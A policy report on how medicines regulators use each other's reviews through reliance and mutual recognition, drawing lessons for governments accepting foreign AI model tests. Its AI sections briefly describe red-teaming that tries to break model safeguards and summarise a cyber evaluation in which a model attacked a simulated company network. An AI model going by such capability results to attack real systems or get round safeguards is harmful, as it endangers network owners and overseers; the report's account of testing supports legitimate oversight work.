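# Reliance and mutual recognition in medicines regulation, and what they teach about accepting foreign AI tests

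## What medicines regulators and AI testers check, and why they use each other's work

Medicines regulators use one another's work in two main ways, reliance and mutual recognition. Under reliance, an authority gives weight to a foreign authority's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. Under mutual recognition, each side commits to accepting specified results from the other without repeating the assessment. Medicines regulators have used both for decades. Governments have run dedicated bodies for testing advanced AI models only since 2023, and they now face a similar choice about foreign test results.

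### The two checks on a medicine

Before a medicine reaches patients, regulators check whether the drug works well enough and is safe enough to be sold, and whether the factory makes every batch as it should. Both checks are needed because a good drug can still be dangerous if the factory is badly run.

A company needs a marketing authorisation to sell a medicine. In the EU's central procedure, it applies for one to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The application must cover the drug's purity and stability, how it acts in the body, its benefits and side effects in patients, and a plan for managing risks after launch. Most of this evidence comes from studies the company pays for, but EU law defines what kind of evidence it must submit, and the studies must follow international rules on design, recording and reporting. Two members of an expert committee, from different countries, independently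 assess the file, each with a team of assessors. Other members review both assessments, and the committee sends the company questions. An unresolved major objection, for instance to how the company studied the drug or to the size of the benefit, rules out approval. The governing principle is that the drug's benefits must outweigh its risks in its target patients.

Under the timetable in EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the committee has at most 210 days of active evaluation time to make a recommendation. The European Commission then takes the legally binding decision, as EUPATI's guide for patients, *Assessment, opinion and EC decision*, explains. An authorisation holds in every EU state and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. EMA also publishes an assessment report with the data and the committee's reasons, so regulators elsewhere can read how the committee reached its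 recommendation.

Regulators also check the factory. Inspectors visit the plant to see whether it follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on how companies make medicines and control their quality. They then write a report that lists and grades the plant's deficiencies. The most serious grade, "critical", is for a fault that has led to a harmful product or creates a significant risk of one. In the EU, the member states' national authorities do the inspecting and the EMA coordinates them. The authority that made the visit issues a GMP certificate if the plant complies, and may enter a statement of non-compliance in a shared database if it does not. The public can access the database through EMA's *EudraGMP Homepage*. A certificate describes the plant at the time of the visit, and normally nobody should rely on it after three years. To make medicines in the EU or import them, a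 firm also needs a manufacturing and importation authorisation from the national authority where it operates.

European authorities issued 2,436 GMP certificates and 17 statements of non-compliance in 2025, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*. Medicines from a plant with a statement of non-compliance cannot go on sale in the EU. When inspectors find faults, the company must agree a corrective plan with them and carry it out.

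### Why authorities repeat each other's work

One factory often supplies many countries, but each country's regulator answers to its own public for the medicines that patients there take. Every regulator therefore has a reason to send its own inspectors to the same plant. Differences in law give them another reason. Inspection reports can also contain confidential information, so authorities often black out parts before sharing them, and it is hard to base a decision on an incomplete report.

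Much of the EU's medicine supply comes from abroad. According to EMA's press release on the EU's agreement with the United States, *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017), around 40% of finished medicines on the EU market came from overseas, and around 85% of medicines sold in the EU had at least one manufacturing step outside it. 80% of the manufacturers of active ingredients (the substances that give a medicine its effect) were also outside the EU. These figures are nine years old, and they measure the EU's exposure to foreign factories, not the number of repeated visits. But they show why an inspectorate would need to be very large to inspect every factory itself.

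The US National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020), written by an expert committee at the request of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), concluded that no regulator has the resources to meet all its public health responsibilities alone. The shortage is severe in poorer countries. The report cites a World Health Organization estimate that about 100 of the organisation's 194 member states lack a medicines agency able to meet even the basic requirements.

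When inspectors visit a plant that a competent colleague has just inspected, they have less time for riskier sites. Manufacturers have to host each inspection, and they may also have to retest imported batches that were already tested in the country of origin. EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)* lists fewer duplicate inspections, less retesting and wider inspection coverage of the global supply chain among the benefits of such agreements.

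The EMA's counts for 2025 give some support to the argument about riskier sites. Plants outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) received 433 of the 2,436 certificates but 10 of the 17 statements of non-compliance. That is roughly one statement for every 43 certificates, compared with one for every 286 inside the area. None of the ten concerned a plant in the United States, which accounted for 160 certificates. The numbers are small, and authorities choose many sites because they suspect problems there, so these figures are not reliable failure rates. Still, they fit the view that an extra visit to a plant under a strong regulator tends to find fewer problems than a visit elsewhere.

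It is harder to establish how much money and time the agreements save. The National Academies committee found that they generally contain no measures for judging their effects, and that data on those effects are scarce. Repeating an inspection also has some value, since a second team may notice what the first one missed. The case for using foreign work is strong mainly because no one can check everything everywhere.

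### What an AI evaluation is, and what an AI institute does

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and check how well a model's safeguards stand up to people trying to get round them. An AI institute is a government body that runs such tests on the most advanced models. Britain set up the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026, after a presidential order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

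The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first year, describes the main techniques:

- Automated tests put large sets of questions or tasks to a model and score the answers by computer. They are quick and cover a lot of ground, but they do not resemble real use very closely.
- Agent evaluations give the model tools, such as access to a computer system, and a task with many steps to complete on its own.
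- In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time with the model, probing what it can do and trying to break its safeguards.
- Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model's help and how well they do it with existing tools such as internet search.

At the time the institute arranged these in tiers. Automated tests took a few days. A worrying result led to one or two weeks of closer manual work and, if the concern held up, expert studies lasting several weeks. Much of the effort goes into elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and additional training a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. A tester who does this badly will report that a model cannot do something when it can. Developers often give CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers learn little about the underlying ability of a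 model that refuses every dangerous request (NIST, 2026).

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is a good example of a finished AI test report. Claude Mythos Preview was a new model from the American company Anthropic. The institute gave it hacking puzzles, and it solved 73% of those at expert level. The institute also had it attack a simulated company network. A complete attack took 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed, and completed 22 steps on average. The institute noted several limits of the test: the simulated network had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and performance was still improving at the largest computing budget tried. It concluded that the model could attack small,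 weakly defended systems once it had access to a network, but said it could not tell whether the model could also attack well-defended ones. The report gave organisations advice on basic security and did not rule on whether Anthropic might release the model.

A medicines regulator's decision to grant or refuse a marketing authorisation has legal force. An AI institute's evaluation report instead provides measurements, an account of their limits and perhaps some advice. In its early days, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) said that it was "not a regulator", did not aim to designate any system as safe, and took no responsibility for companies' release decisions. It took this position partly because it considered the science too young for an evaluation to serve as a certificate of safety.

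Other institutes started out in much the same position. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were technical bodies without regulatory powers, unlike the EU's AI Office, which does regulate. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute still has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. For most institutes, then, the nearest equivalent in medicines is an inspector's report on a factory, except that no certificate follows the report and the institute has no legal right of access.

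### Why states would use each other's AI tests

Some of the reasons medicines regulators use each other's work also apply to AI. People in many countries use the same models, but few countries make them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the US and China together produced almost nine in ten of the notable models of 2024. Skilled testers are scarce, and the deeper tests take weeks. Developers would also have to deal with every government that wanted to run its own tests. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), warns of overlapping national testing regimes with confusing standards.

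Access is a much more important reason to rely on foreign tests in AI than in medicines. A medicines regulator controls entry to its market, so a manufacturer that shuts out the inspectors risks losing the right to sell there. An institute that works by voluntary agreement has no such power over AI developers. According to CEPA, the British institute was the only body outside the US with access to Claude Mythos Preview. After it published its results, Britain's technology secretary told Reuters that many other countries wanted to learn from its work (*UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). By September, even Britain lacked access to one model. The institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts. A medicines regulator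 that accepts a foreign factory inspection could usually have made the visit itself, but a government that accepts a foreign AI test may have no way of running it. That makes the test result more valuable to the government and also harder to check.

### From no deference to binding recognition

How far an authority defers to a foreign one is a matter of degree. Four positions mark out the range:

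- No deference: the authority disregards foreign results and does the whole check itself.
- Information sharing: authorities exchange reports, warnings and methods, but each still carries out its own full assessment.
- Reliance: the authority lets a foreign assessment inform its decision or replace part of its own work, and may still decide differently.
- Binding recognition: a legal rule obliges the authority to accept specified foreign results without assessing the matter again, as the EU–US agreement on factory inspections normally does.

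Governments have to choose whether to weigh each other's AI test results or be bound by them. If an institute abroad reported that a new model could break into a defended company network, or that it tried and failed, a government that relies on the report would have its own experts read it. They would ask which version of the model the testers had, for how long, and how hard they tried to get it to succeed, and might repeat a few of the tests if they could get access. A government under a rule of binding recognition would have to accept the finding as settled. It would still have to decide for itself what to do about the model, because most institutes issue no verdict that another government could recognise.

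## Reliance: using a foreign review while keeping the decision

Medicines regulators have long weighed each other's reviews, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has set out how they should do this.

### The line between reliance and recognition

WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) defines reliance and recognition. An authority practises reliance when it "takes into account and gives significant weight to" an assessment by another authority or trusted institution, while staying accountable for its own decision. Recognition is "acceptance of the regulatory decision of another regulator or trusted institution". WHO adds that before recognising a decision, an authority should have evidence that the other party's requirements are sufficient to meet its own.

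The choice between recognition and reliance affects who answers for mistakes. A recognising authority can tell its critics that the law obliged it to accept the result, but a relying authority cannot. WHO says that recognition usually requires formal and binding legal provisions, whereas an authority can adopt reliance as a matter of policy if its national law does not rule it out. Recognition also removes the need for any further assessment, while reliance nearly always involves some, though it may be very little.

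WHO treats recognition as a special, more formal kind of reliance, and in day-to-day work the two can look much the same. Under reliance, an authority might confirm that a drug is the one a foreign regulator approved, read the foreign report and approve the drug a few weeks later. Its staff would have done little more than they would under a recognition rule. But if something in the report worries them, they can ask for more data or refuse approval, whereas under recognition they would have to accept the foreign result unless the law gave them an exception.

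Britain had to choose between the two for medical devices. In February 2026 its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), consulted on indefinitely accepting the CE mark, the label for devices that meet EU requirements. *The UK's MHRA Opens Public Consultation On Indefinite CE Mark Recognition* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, describes two options for devices that Britain puts in a higher risk class than the EU does. Britain could accept the mark with no further steps, or it could use a "reliance route", on which the MHRA and the bodies it approves would give the EU assessment significant weight, carry out their own review and stay responsible for the outcome.

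The UK government chose in October 2026 to recognise the EU's CE mark on medical devices and dropped the reliance route as an unnecessary burden, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK Government Announces Indefinite Recognition Of EU CE Marks For Medical Devices* (2026). It still has to pass the legislation. The arrangement is one-way and covers most of the market, since more than 90% of devices registered for supply in Great Britain carry the EU mark.

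### How an authority reaches a decision by reliance

Suppose a regulator in a hot, humid country receives an application for a tablet that the EMA has already recommended for approval. The regulator should already have decided whether it trusts the EMA. WHO wants each authority to publish a list of its reference authorities and its criteria for choosing them, such as a foreign authority's use of international standards, its reputation, and how similar its medicines are to those on the local market. An authority that cannot judge foreign regulators alone can use an outside evaluation, such as WHO's programme for assessing regulators and listing those that pass.

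Next, the regulator needs the reference authority's assessment report. It can start with the public version, if there is one. If that leaves out too much, the manufacturer should supply a fuller version, or the regulator can ask the reference authority directly, which may require the manufacturer's consent and a confidentiality agreement. WHO counts the lack of complete assessments among the major barriers to reliance.

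The regulator then has to confirm that the tablet is the same product. WHO's test for "sameness" covers the ingredients and their amounts, the strength, the form, the intended use, the manufacturing process and the suppliers of the active ingredient. If the manufacturer has changed its supplier since the European report, the report describes a slightly different product, and somebody has to assess whether the change matters. This check depends largely on the manufacturer, which has to confirm that the product is the same and report anything it has learned since it filed the original application.

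Even a sound report on the right product may not apply locally. Patients in the second country may have other illnesses or take other medicines, and either can change the balance of benefit and risk. A tablet that keeps for years in a European pharmacy may spoil sooner in heat and humidity, so the regulator may want separate stability data. If doubts remain, it can review selected parts of the underlying data itself, using the foreign report as a guide, before it makes its decision.

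WHO describes four levels of effort an authority can put into reliance when deciding on a marketing authorisation. At the lightest, the authority verifies that the product is the same as the one reviewed abroad, which WHO says it should always do. At the second, it also confirms that the foreign conclusions apply locally. At the third, it carries out an abridged assessment of the data on quality, safety and efficacy. The most demanding is joint assessment, in which two or more authorities divide up the file, or one writes a first review and the others help to finish it. Joint assessment differs from the other levels because there is no finished foreign decision to rely on. The partners examine the evidence together and then each decide separately. WHO leaves the choice of level to each authority, which should take account of the type of product, its own resources and expertise, and its country's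 health needs.

### Reliance on top of reliance

If country B approves a drug based on country A's review, country C could in turn rely on B's approval. All three countries would then have approved the drug, but only A would have examined the evidence in full. Anything A missed would carry over to the other two approvals, and C might mistake B's approval for an independent review. WHO recommends that authorities rely on the original assessment, though it allows exceptions.

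The UK accepts only foreign approvals that followed a full, standalone review. Canada's Reliance Order, in force since July 15, 2026, lets Health Canada treat part of a drug review as complete when a trusted foreign regulator has already done it. Mondaq's *Ministerial Reliance Order Permitting Health Canada To Rely On Decisions* says one of the conditions is that the foreign approval must not itself have relied on another regulator's decision, unless the two carried out a joint review and Canada lists that partnership. The exception fits the reason for the rule, since partners in a joint review all help examine the evidence.

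### A worked case: the UK's International Recognition Procedure

Since January 1, 2024, companies have been able to use an approval from one of several foreign regulators to seek a faster decision from the MHRA through the International Recognition Procedure. Despite its name, the procedure is a form of reliance. Under the September 2025 version of its main guidance, *International Recognition Procedure*, the MHRA makes a "targeted assessment" of each application and can reject one if the evidence is "insufficiently robust". The procedure replaced the EC Decision Reliance Procedure, which used only EU decisions. Companies had made 161 applications under that earlier scheme by November 2022, and the MHRA took 62 days on average to decide, with a range of 1 to 244, according to MHRA's *Freedom of Information request (FOI 22/737)* (2024).

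The eligible reference authorities are now the national regulators of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States, the EMA, and the national authorities of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The MHRA drew up this list, but the company picks the authority from it. An MHRA spokesperson said in Pink Sheet's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* that applications based on EU approvals tend to go faster than those based on US or Canadian approvals because they more often qualify for the quicker of the procedure's two routes.

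Letting the company choose also creates a risk that a firm turned down by one regulator could present the approval of a more lenient one. The MHRA therefore requires the company to state whether any other reference authority has refused the product, or whether the company has withdrawn an application, and to give the reasons. The company must also report significant delays elsewhere.

The two routes differ mainly in how much the MHRA expects to check. The age limit for Route B was among the revisions that took effect on July 13, 2026, according to a summary by Cell and Gene Therapy Catapult, a British innovation centre.

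| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum age of the foreign approval | 2 years | 5 years (previously 10) |
| Time limit | 60 days | 110 days |
| Pause for the company to answer questions | None | One, at day 70, for up to 60 days; the company can ask for longer |
| Typical product | Made by the same process as the one approved abroad, with none of the Route B features | First of its class, a gene or cell therapy, or a drug whose main trial had no comparison group |
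| If major objections remain | The application may move to Route B | The MHRA takes expert advice and switches to its 210-day national timetable |

Any one of more than twenty features sends an application to Route B. Some concern the strength of the evidence, such as when the foreign regulator granted only a conditional approval. Others concern things the foreign regulator did not examine, such as an additional factory or later trial data. One applies when the foreign assessment used a scientific guideline that the MHRA has not adopted. The list is therefore a set of rules about where foreign work is likely to fall short.

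The company first submits a form that establishes the route, then the file that the foreign regulator reviewed, every version of that regulator's assessment reports, the approval decision and a list of differences between the two applications. For a US approval, the package includes the separate medical, statistical, chemistry and pharmacology reviews, along with the regulator's questions and the company's answers. The supplement to MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* requires the foreign assessment to be complete, in English and free of redactions except for personal information. MHRA will not start work without the reports, which let British reviewers see how their foreign colleagues reached a conclusion and what worried them.

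Staff then carry out a limited review on Route A or a targeted one on Route B, where they may also consult the Commission on Human Medicines, the MHRA's expert advisers. The guidance doesn't give an exhaustive list of reasons for departing from the foreign decision. Weak evidence for the drug is reason enough, and the guidance doesn't require the MHRA to show that the other regulator made a mistake. If foreign regulators have reached different decisions on the same drug, MHRA specialists may examine the data in depth and take longer. The MHRA also applies its own definition of a medicine, however other countries classify the product.

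An MHRA authorisation does not automatically lapse if the foreign regulator later withdraws its approval. The company has to tell the MHRA promptly about anything that could change the balance of benefits and risks, and the MHRA then makes its own new decision.

MHRA (2026) reported that it decided every recognition application on time in September 2026, and 96% of them on time between April and September. The median was 60 days on Route A and 109 on Route B. These are almost exactly the time limits, which suggests that decision times depend on the deadlines at least as much as on the workload. Established medicines took a median of 200 days on the ordinary national route, so recognition seems to save them a lot of time. The saving is much less clear for new active substances, which took a median of only 86 days on the national route that month, less than the Route B median. One month of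 data is weak evidence, and the mix of products on the two routes probably differs.

These monthly figures do not include the number of cases. The best count is in *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure* by Wang, Zhang and Uddin, three consultants who obtained the data through a freedom of information request. They found that 456 applications had received decisions by May 1, 2025. They counted 25 active substances, 14 of them on Route B. Of those 14, 11 relied on EMA decisions, two on US decisions and one on a Canadian decision. Reviews of new active substances on Route B took 184 days on average, compared with a limit of 110. Pauses while companies answered questions, or cases that moved to the national timetable, could explain much of the gap.

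Neither set of figures shows how often the MHRA disagrees with a reference authority. An application counts as decided on time whether it was approved or refused, and the 456 decisions may include refusals. A published refusal rate would be the most direct evidence of how the agency uses its freedom to disagree, though a low rate would be hard to interpret. It could mean that reviewers defer too readily, or that drugs that have passed a full review by the FDA or the EMA usually meet the MHRA's standards too.

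### When the right to decide is only formal

The MHRA is equipped to reject a foreign review. By its own figures, it had a headcount of 1,693 in 2026, and it reported with its latest annual accounts that WHO has designated it a listed authority. When a foreign review leaves serious doubts, the agency can run a full national assessment instead. Many regulators lack that option, and by the WHO estimate cited earlier, about 100 countries have no agency that meets even the basic requirements. The law in such a country may allow the regulator to reject a foreign conclusion, but the regulator has little basis for doing so if nobody there can follow the statistics of a clinical trial.

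Under a scheme dating from 1969, an importing country can ask the exporting country's authorities for a certificate about a medicine. WHO reports that regulators in many places, including Benin, Bolivia, Cameroon and Haiti, use these certificates in place of a full or partial review. These regulators still make the decision in law. But a certificate mostly shows that another authority was satisfied. It includes little of the reasoning a reviewer would need in order to disagree, so a regulator that depends on certificates can do little to test the judgement behind them. Depending on certificates in this way comes close to recognition in practice, without the evidence of equivalent standards that WHO thinks recognition should be based on. Using certificates does not prove that a regulator is weak, since Hong Kong is also on WHO's list and some of these authorities replace only part of a review.

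WHO says that reliance requires competence on both sides. The reference authority must work to international standards within a sound regulatory system. The relying authority needs senior staff and experts who can apply foreign information well to local conditions. It must also maintain its own expertise for work that no foreign regulator will do, such as tracking side effects among local patients. WHO insists that reliance is no substitute for a capable national regulator. It also points to a survey that found reliance was common, especially among well-resourced authorities, so the practice is not just a stopgap for poor countries.

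This is the right standard, but it does not fully answer the objection. WHO also accepts that some authorities use reliance to gain expertise they lack, and that differences in standards need not prevent reliance, particularly where the relying authority has limited capacity. The regulators with the most to gain are often the least able to check the reviews they receive. WHO can recommend that an authority keep competent reviewers, but it cannot make a government pay for them, and an agency that handles fewer full reviews may lose both fee income and practice. WHO therefore asks authorities to plan their funding so that reliance does not erode their skills.

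Some arrangements narrow the gap. In WHO's collaborative registration procedure, participating regulators, most of them in low- and middle-income countries, receive unredacted assessment and inspection reports if the manufacturer consents. They also get guidance on using the reports and are expected to decide within 90 days. WHO judges that the procedure has sped up decisions and built capacity, though it is evaluating its own scheme. In southern Africa, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing medicines jointly under the name ZAZIBONA. The group makes recommendations, but each country still decides for itself. Reviewers from a small agency learn more by working through a file with colleagues than they would by reading a finished assessment.

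How much a regulator really decides for itself also depends on the question. A small regulator may know better than the EMA which diseases its patients have and how hot its warehouses get, and it can make a well-founded decision about whether a tablet will survive there. But if it has nobody who can check whether the trial data support the claimed benefit, it is accepting a foreign judgement on that question, even if it issues the authorisation in its own name.

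## Binding recognition: how the EU–US agreement on factory inspections works

Since November 1, 2017, the EU and the United States have each had a legal duty to accept the other's inspection documents for most medicines, even though both have inspectorates that can check factories almost anywhere. By contrast, a regulator that cannot check a foreign review ends up accepting it, whatever the law requires.

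The EU and the US first agreed to recognise each other's factory inspections in 1998 but never fully put that agreement into practice. The current rules are in an annex they signed in early 2017, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (2017). The annex covers one American agency, the FDA, and the national inspectorates of the EU member states. The FDA now recognises the inspectorates of all 27 member states for human medicines.

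### The duty to accept, and what acceptance means

Under Article 8(1), each side must recognise the other's inspections and accept "official GMPs documents" from a recognised authority, meaning one that has passed the other side's assessment. The duty applies to factories in that authority's own territory. The documents include inspection reports, the EU's certificates and statements of non-compliance, and the FDA's warning letters and import alerts.

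Article 8(5) then defines acceptance narrowly, as relying "on the factual findings in such document". Suppose Italian inspectors report that a plant had no cleaning records for three batches, and that staff had written down test results before running the tests. The FDA has to accept both findings as fact, but it can decide for itself what should follow. The Italian authority might accept a corrective plan and issue a certificate, while the FDA might send a warning letter or hold up a new drug that the company plans to make there.

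Under the annex's definition of equivalence, the EU may treat the FDA's system as equivalent if its inspections and documents provide enough information to determine whether a plant meets each side's own legal requirements. The two systems need not have identical procedures.

The FDA sorts inspections into three classes, depending on whether the faults call for no action, voluntary correction by the company or official action. Its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for the 2025 fiscal year puts 61 inspections by foreign partners into the same classes as 1,248 FDA inspections. The FDA thus treats a European report as a set of observations and records the outcome on its own scale.

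WHO defines recognition as accepting another regulator's decision. By that definition the EU–US agreement is unusual, since it requires each side to accept the other's evidence but lets each make its own decision. The annex's stated purpose is to exchange documents and rely on the facts in them.

Article 8(5) makes the line between fact and judgement look clearer than it is. The annex defines fourteen terms, but not "factual finding". A missing record is plainly a fact, but inspection reports also contain many statements that are partly judgements, such as that a plant's quality system was "inadequate". An authority that accepts the findings also relies on the inspectors' choices about where to look. If they never opened the laboratory's notebooks, the importing authority has no findings about the notebooks to judge.

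### One inspection report, step by step

Suppose the FDA wants to know the condition of an Irish tablet factory that supplies American pharmacies, and Ireland's regulator, the Health Products Regulatory Authority (HPRA), inspected it last year. Articles 10 and 11 set out what happens next.

1. The FDA asks the HPRA for its report. The HPRA has 30 calendar days from the date of the request to send it.
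2. FDA staff read the report. If it answers their questions, they can use it in place of a visit of their own.
3. If they decide that the plant needs a new inspection, perhaps because the report does not cover a new production line, the FDA has to notify the HPRA and ask it to do the work. The written request must give the reason, the precise issues to examine and a timetable. A copy goes to the EMA.
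4. The HPRA has 15 calendar days to acknowledge the request and confirm whether it will inspect in the time proposed. If it thinks that an existing or forthcoming document already covers the issues, it should tell the FDA and share the document if asked.
5. If the HPRA declines, the FDA has the right to inspect the factory itself, and the HPRA has the right to join the visit.

The same steps apply when a European authority wants to know about an American plant. The authorities can share full inspection reports because the European Commission, the EMA and the FDA signed a confidentiality arrangement in August 2017 that covers trade secrets and other confidential information, according to EMA's page about the agreements. Blacked-out reports are a common obstacle to using foreign inspections, and the arrangement removes it.

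The 15-day limit applies only to the reply. The annex sets no maximum time for the new inspection, so a timely result depends on whether the home authority can meet the timetable that the other side proposes. According to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, FDA officials said that European regulators may not complete some of these inspections by the time the FDA needs the results, and the FDA then has to do them itself. GAO does not say how often this happens.

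Each side must also run an alert system to warn the other, without waiting for a request, about recalls, quality defects, falsified medicines and serious shortages.

### The ways out

Both sides kept the power to protect their own patients. The annex gives them four ways to depart from the normal practice of accepting each other's work.

| Way out | When a side can use it | Whom it must tell | Can the other side block it? |
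|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a document, Article 8(2) | In specific circumstances, such as a flawed report or a product defect | The other party and the authority that issued the document, with reasons | No, though the issuing authority can answer questions about it |
| Suspend an authority, Article 13 | When it has objective reasons | The other party and the authority, in writing | No, but either can demand a prompt discussion in the joint committee |
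| Inspect for itself, Article 18 | At any time, as an exception | The other party, in writing and before the visit | No, but the other side's authority can join |
| Inspect after a request fails, Article 11(4) | When the home authority has declined to inspect | The home authority already has the written request | No, but the home authority can join |

Refusing a document is the mildest step. The examples of grounds for refusal in Article 8(2) are material inconsistencies or inadequacies in the report, quality defects found after the product goes on sale, and other specific evidence of serious concern about quality or consumer safety. A general preference for one's own inspectors would not fit this list. The side that refuses may also ask the issuing authority for clarification, and the authority should normally reply with input from a member of the inspection team.

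Suspension applies to every new document from the suspended authority. Earlier documents remain acceptable unless the suspending side decides otherwise on health or safety grounds. The suspension ends only when both parties agree to lift it or the authority passes a reassessment conducted by the suspending side, so the authority cannot return without that side's consent.

Article 18, the safeguard clause, gives an authority the widest freedom to send its own inspectors. It lists no grounds that the authority must show first. The only restraint is that such a visit "should be an exception from the normal practice". The authority must notify the other party beforehand, but the clause does not require it to warn the factory, so a surprise visit to a European factory is still possible. Members of EFPIA, the European research-based drug industry's association, reported seven unannounced FDA inspections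 abroad during 2025, in China, Ireland and Singapore, in its *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026).

No outside body rules on whether a refusal, a suspension or a visit was justified. A Joint Sectoral Committee discusses disagreements, but the FDA and the EU each have one vote and decisions must be unanimous. Only the EU can use the annex's strongest sanction, and only in disputes about the FDA's assessments of European authorities. If the committee cannot settle such a dispute, the EU can give formal notice that it disagrees, and the whole annex then normally ends three months later.

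Even with so many exceptions, the EU–US annex commits regulators to more than reliance does. An authority that practises reliance may never get the full foreign report, whereas a recognised authority under the annex has to send it within 30 days. The FDA also has to treat sending a team to Dublin as an exception and tell the EU in advance, while without the annex it would need no particular reason to go. Regulators can still investigate a serious doubt, and it is hard to imagine either side signing a version that stopped them.

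### Which products and inspections the agreement covers

By June 2026 the agreement covered most medicines on the market, for people and for animals. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) and its page on the agreements give the current position:

- Covered: finished medicines for human use, including medical gases and radioactive medicines; biological medicines made with biotechnology; allergy products; intermediates and active ingredients; and most veterinary medicines.
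- Not yet covered: human vaccines, medicines made from human plasma, and products for clinical trials.
- Excluded: human blood, plasma, tissues and organs; veterinary vaccines and other immunological products for animals; and advanced therapies, such as gene and cell treatments.

The agreement covers herbal and homeopathic products only where the law treats them as medicines. A product must also be regulated by the medicines authorities on both sides. The FDA regulates sunscreens and anti-cavity toothpaste as drugs, but European law treats them as cosmetics, so European medicines inspectors may have no report for the FDA to accept.

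The annex required the joint committee to consider, by July 15, 2022, whether to add vaccines and plasma products, but the pandemic delayed this. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, its public list of recognised authorities, gives July 2025 as the date for reconsidering the question. In June 2026 the two sides had begun technical cooperation but had not yet agreed a date for a decision. In the meantime, an authority that plans a routine inspection of a vaccine or plasma plant on the other side has to notify the local authority and let it join. The committee is supposed to use the experience from these joint visits in its decision.

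The binding duty mainly covers routine inspections of factories that already supply the market. Under the request procedure, one side can ask the other to inspect a factory before a product is approved, but the other side can decline. In practice, routine inspection reports can also help with approval decisions. In fiscal 2025, the FDA used 69 partner inspections to evaluate factories named in pending drug applications, the most in any year so far.

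Recognition can also cover only part of an authority's work. The FDA recognises Malta's inspectorate for human medicines, but not for sterile products, biological products or highly potent drugs. For Slovakia, recognition covers only factories that chemically synthesise a single active ingredient for medicines taken by mouth. Both countries appear on the list of recognised authorities, but an American official who receives a report from either has to check what kind of plant it describes. Partial recognition is a sensible option for a small inspectorate that is good at some kinds of inspection and rarely does others.

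### Fewer tests on imported batches

The agreement also removes a round of laboratory testing. In the EU, a "qualified person" at the company must normally ensure that each batch of medicine from outside the EU passes a set of quality tests after import. Article 9 lifts this responsibility if the medicine was made in the United States and the tests were done there. Each batch must also come with a certificate from the manufacturer, signed by the person who released the batch, stating that it meets the terms of its marketing authorisation.

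In this case the EU accepts a company's test results, and the government inspection gives some assurance that the company's laboratory works properly. The waiver applies in one direction only, because it lifts a requirement of EU law.

The waiver for human medicines could not begin until the FDA had recognised the human-medicines authority of every EU member state. It recognised the last one, Slovakia's, on July 11, 2019. For veterinary medicines, the waiver started on May 29, 2026, when the FDA finished assessing the last veterinary authority. Tying the waiver to these assessments gave companies that ship medicines from the United States to Europe a reason to want the FDA to finish them, although the annex does not state that as the purpose.

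### Inspections in other countries: reliance inside a recognition treaty

The FDA and European inspectors also visit factories in countries such as India and China, where both sides buy large amounts of medicine. Under Article 8(3), a party "may accept" the other's documents about such factories but has no duty to, and Article 8(4) lets each party set its own terms for accepting them. This is reliance, as this report uses the term, even though it is part of a binding agreement.

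The annex does not explain the difference, but its criteria for recognition suggest a reason. An authority must show that it properly oversees the factories in its own jurisdiction and can act against dangerous products. At home, inspectors know a plant's history and can follow up what they find, but both are harder in a third country. A report on a plant in Hyderabad may be just as careful as one on a plant in New Jersey, but the FDA has much less power over what happens in Hyderabad after the inspectors leave.

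The FDA began using European inspections in third countries in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped most of its own travel. The EU took longer. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that in 2023 the EMA described the clause as not yet operational, and that European inspectorates were testing it in a pilot. After evaluating the pilot, the EU's working group of inspectors allowed the clause to be used from October 1, 2025.

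Under the EU's terms, a national authority may rely on an FDA inspection outside the United States after weighing the risk in each case. It may then postpone an EU inspection that it would normally require while assessing a new medicine or a change to an existing one, though the EU inspection may still take place later. Companies have good reason to submit the FDA's report with the application or before it, because EMA (2025) tells applicants that missing evidence of compliance normally triggers an inspection before approval.

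It is unknown how often European authorities have done this. EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) gives the starting date but not the number of cases, and covers only the first three months.

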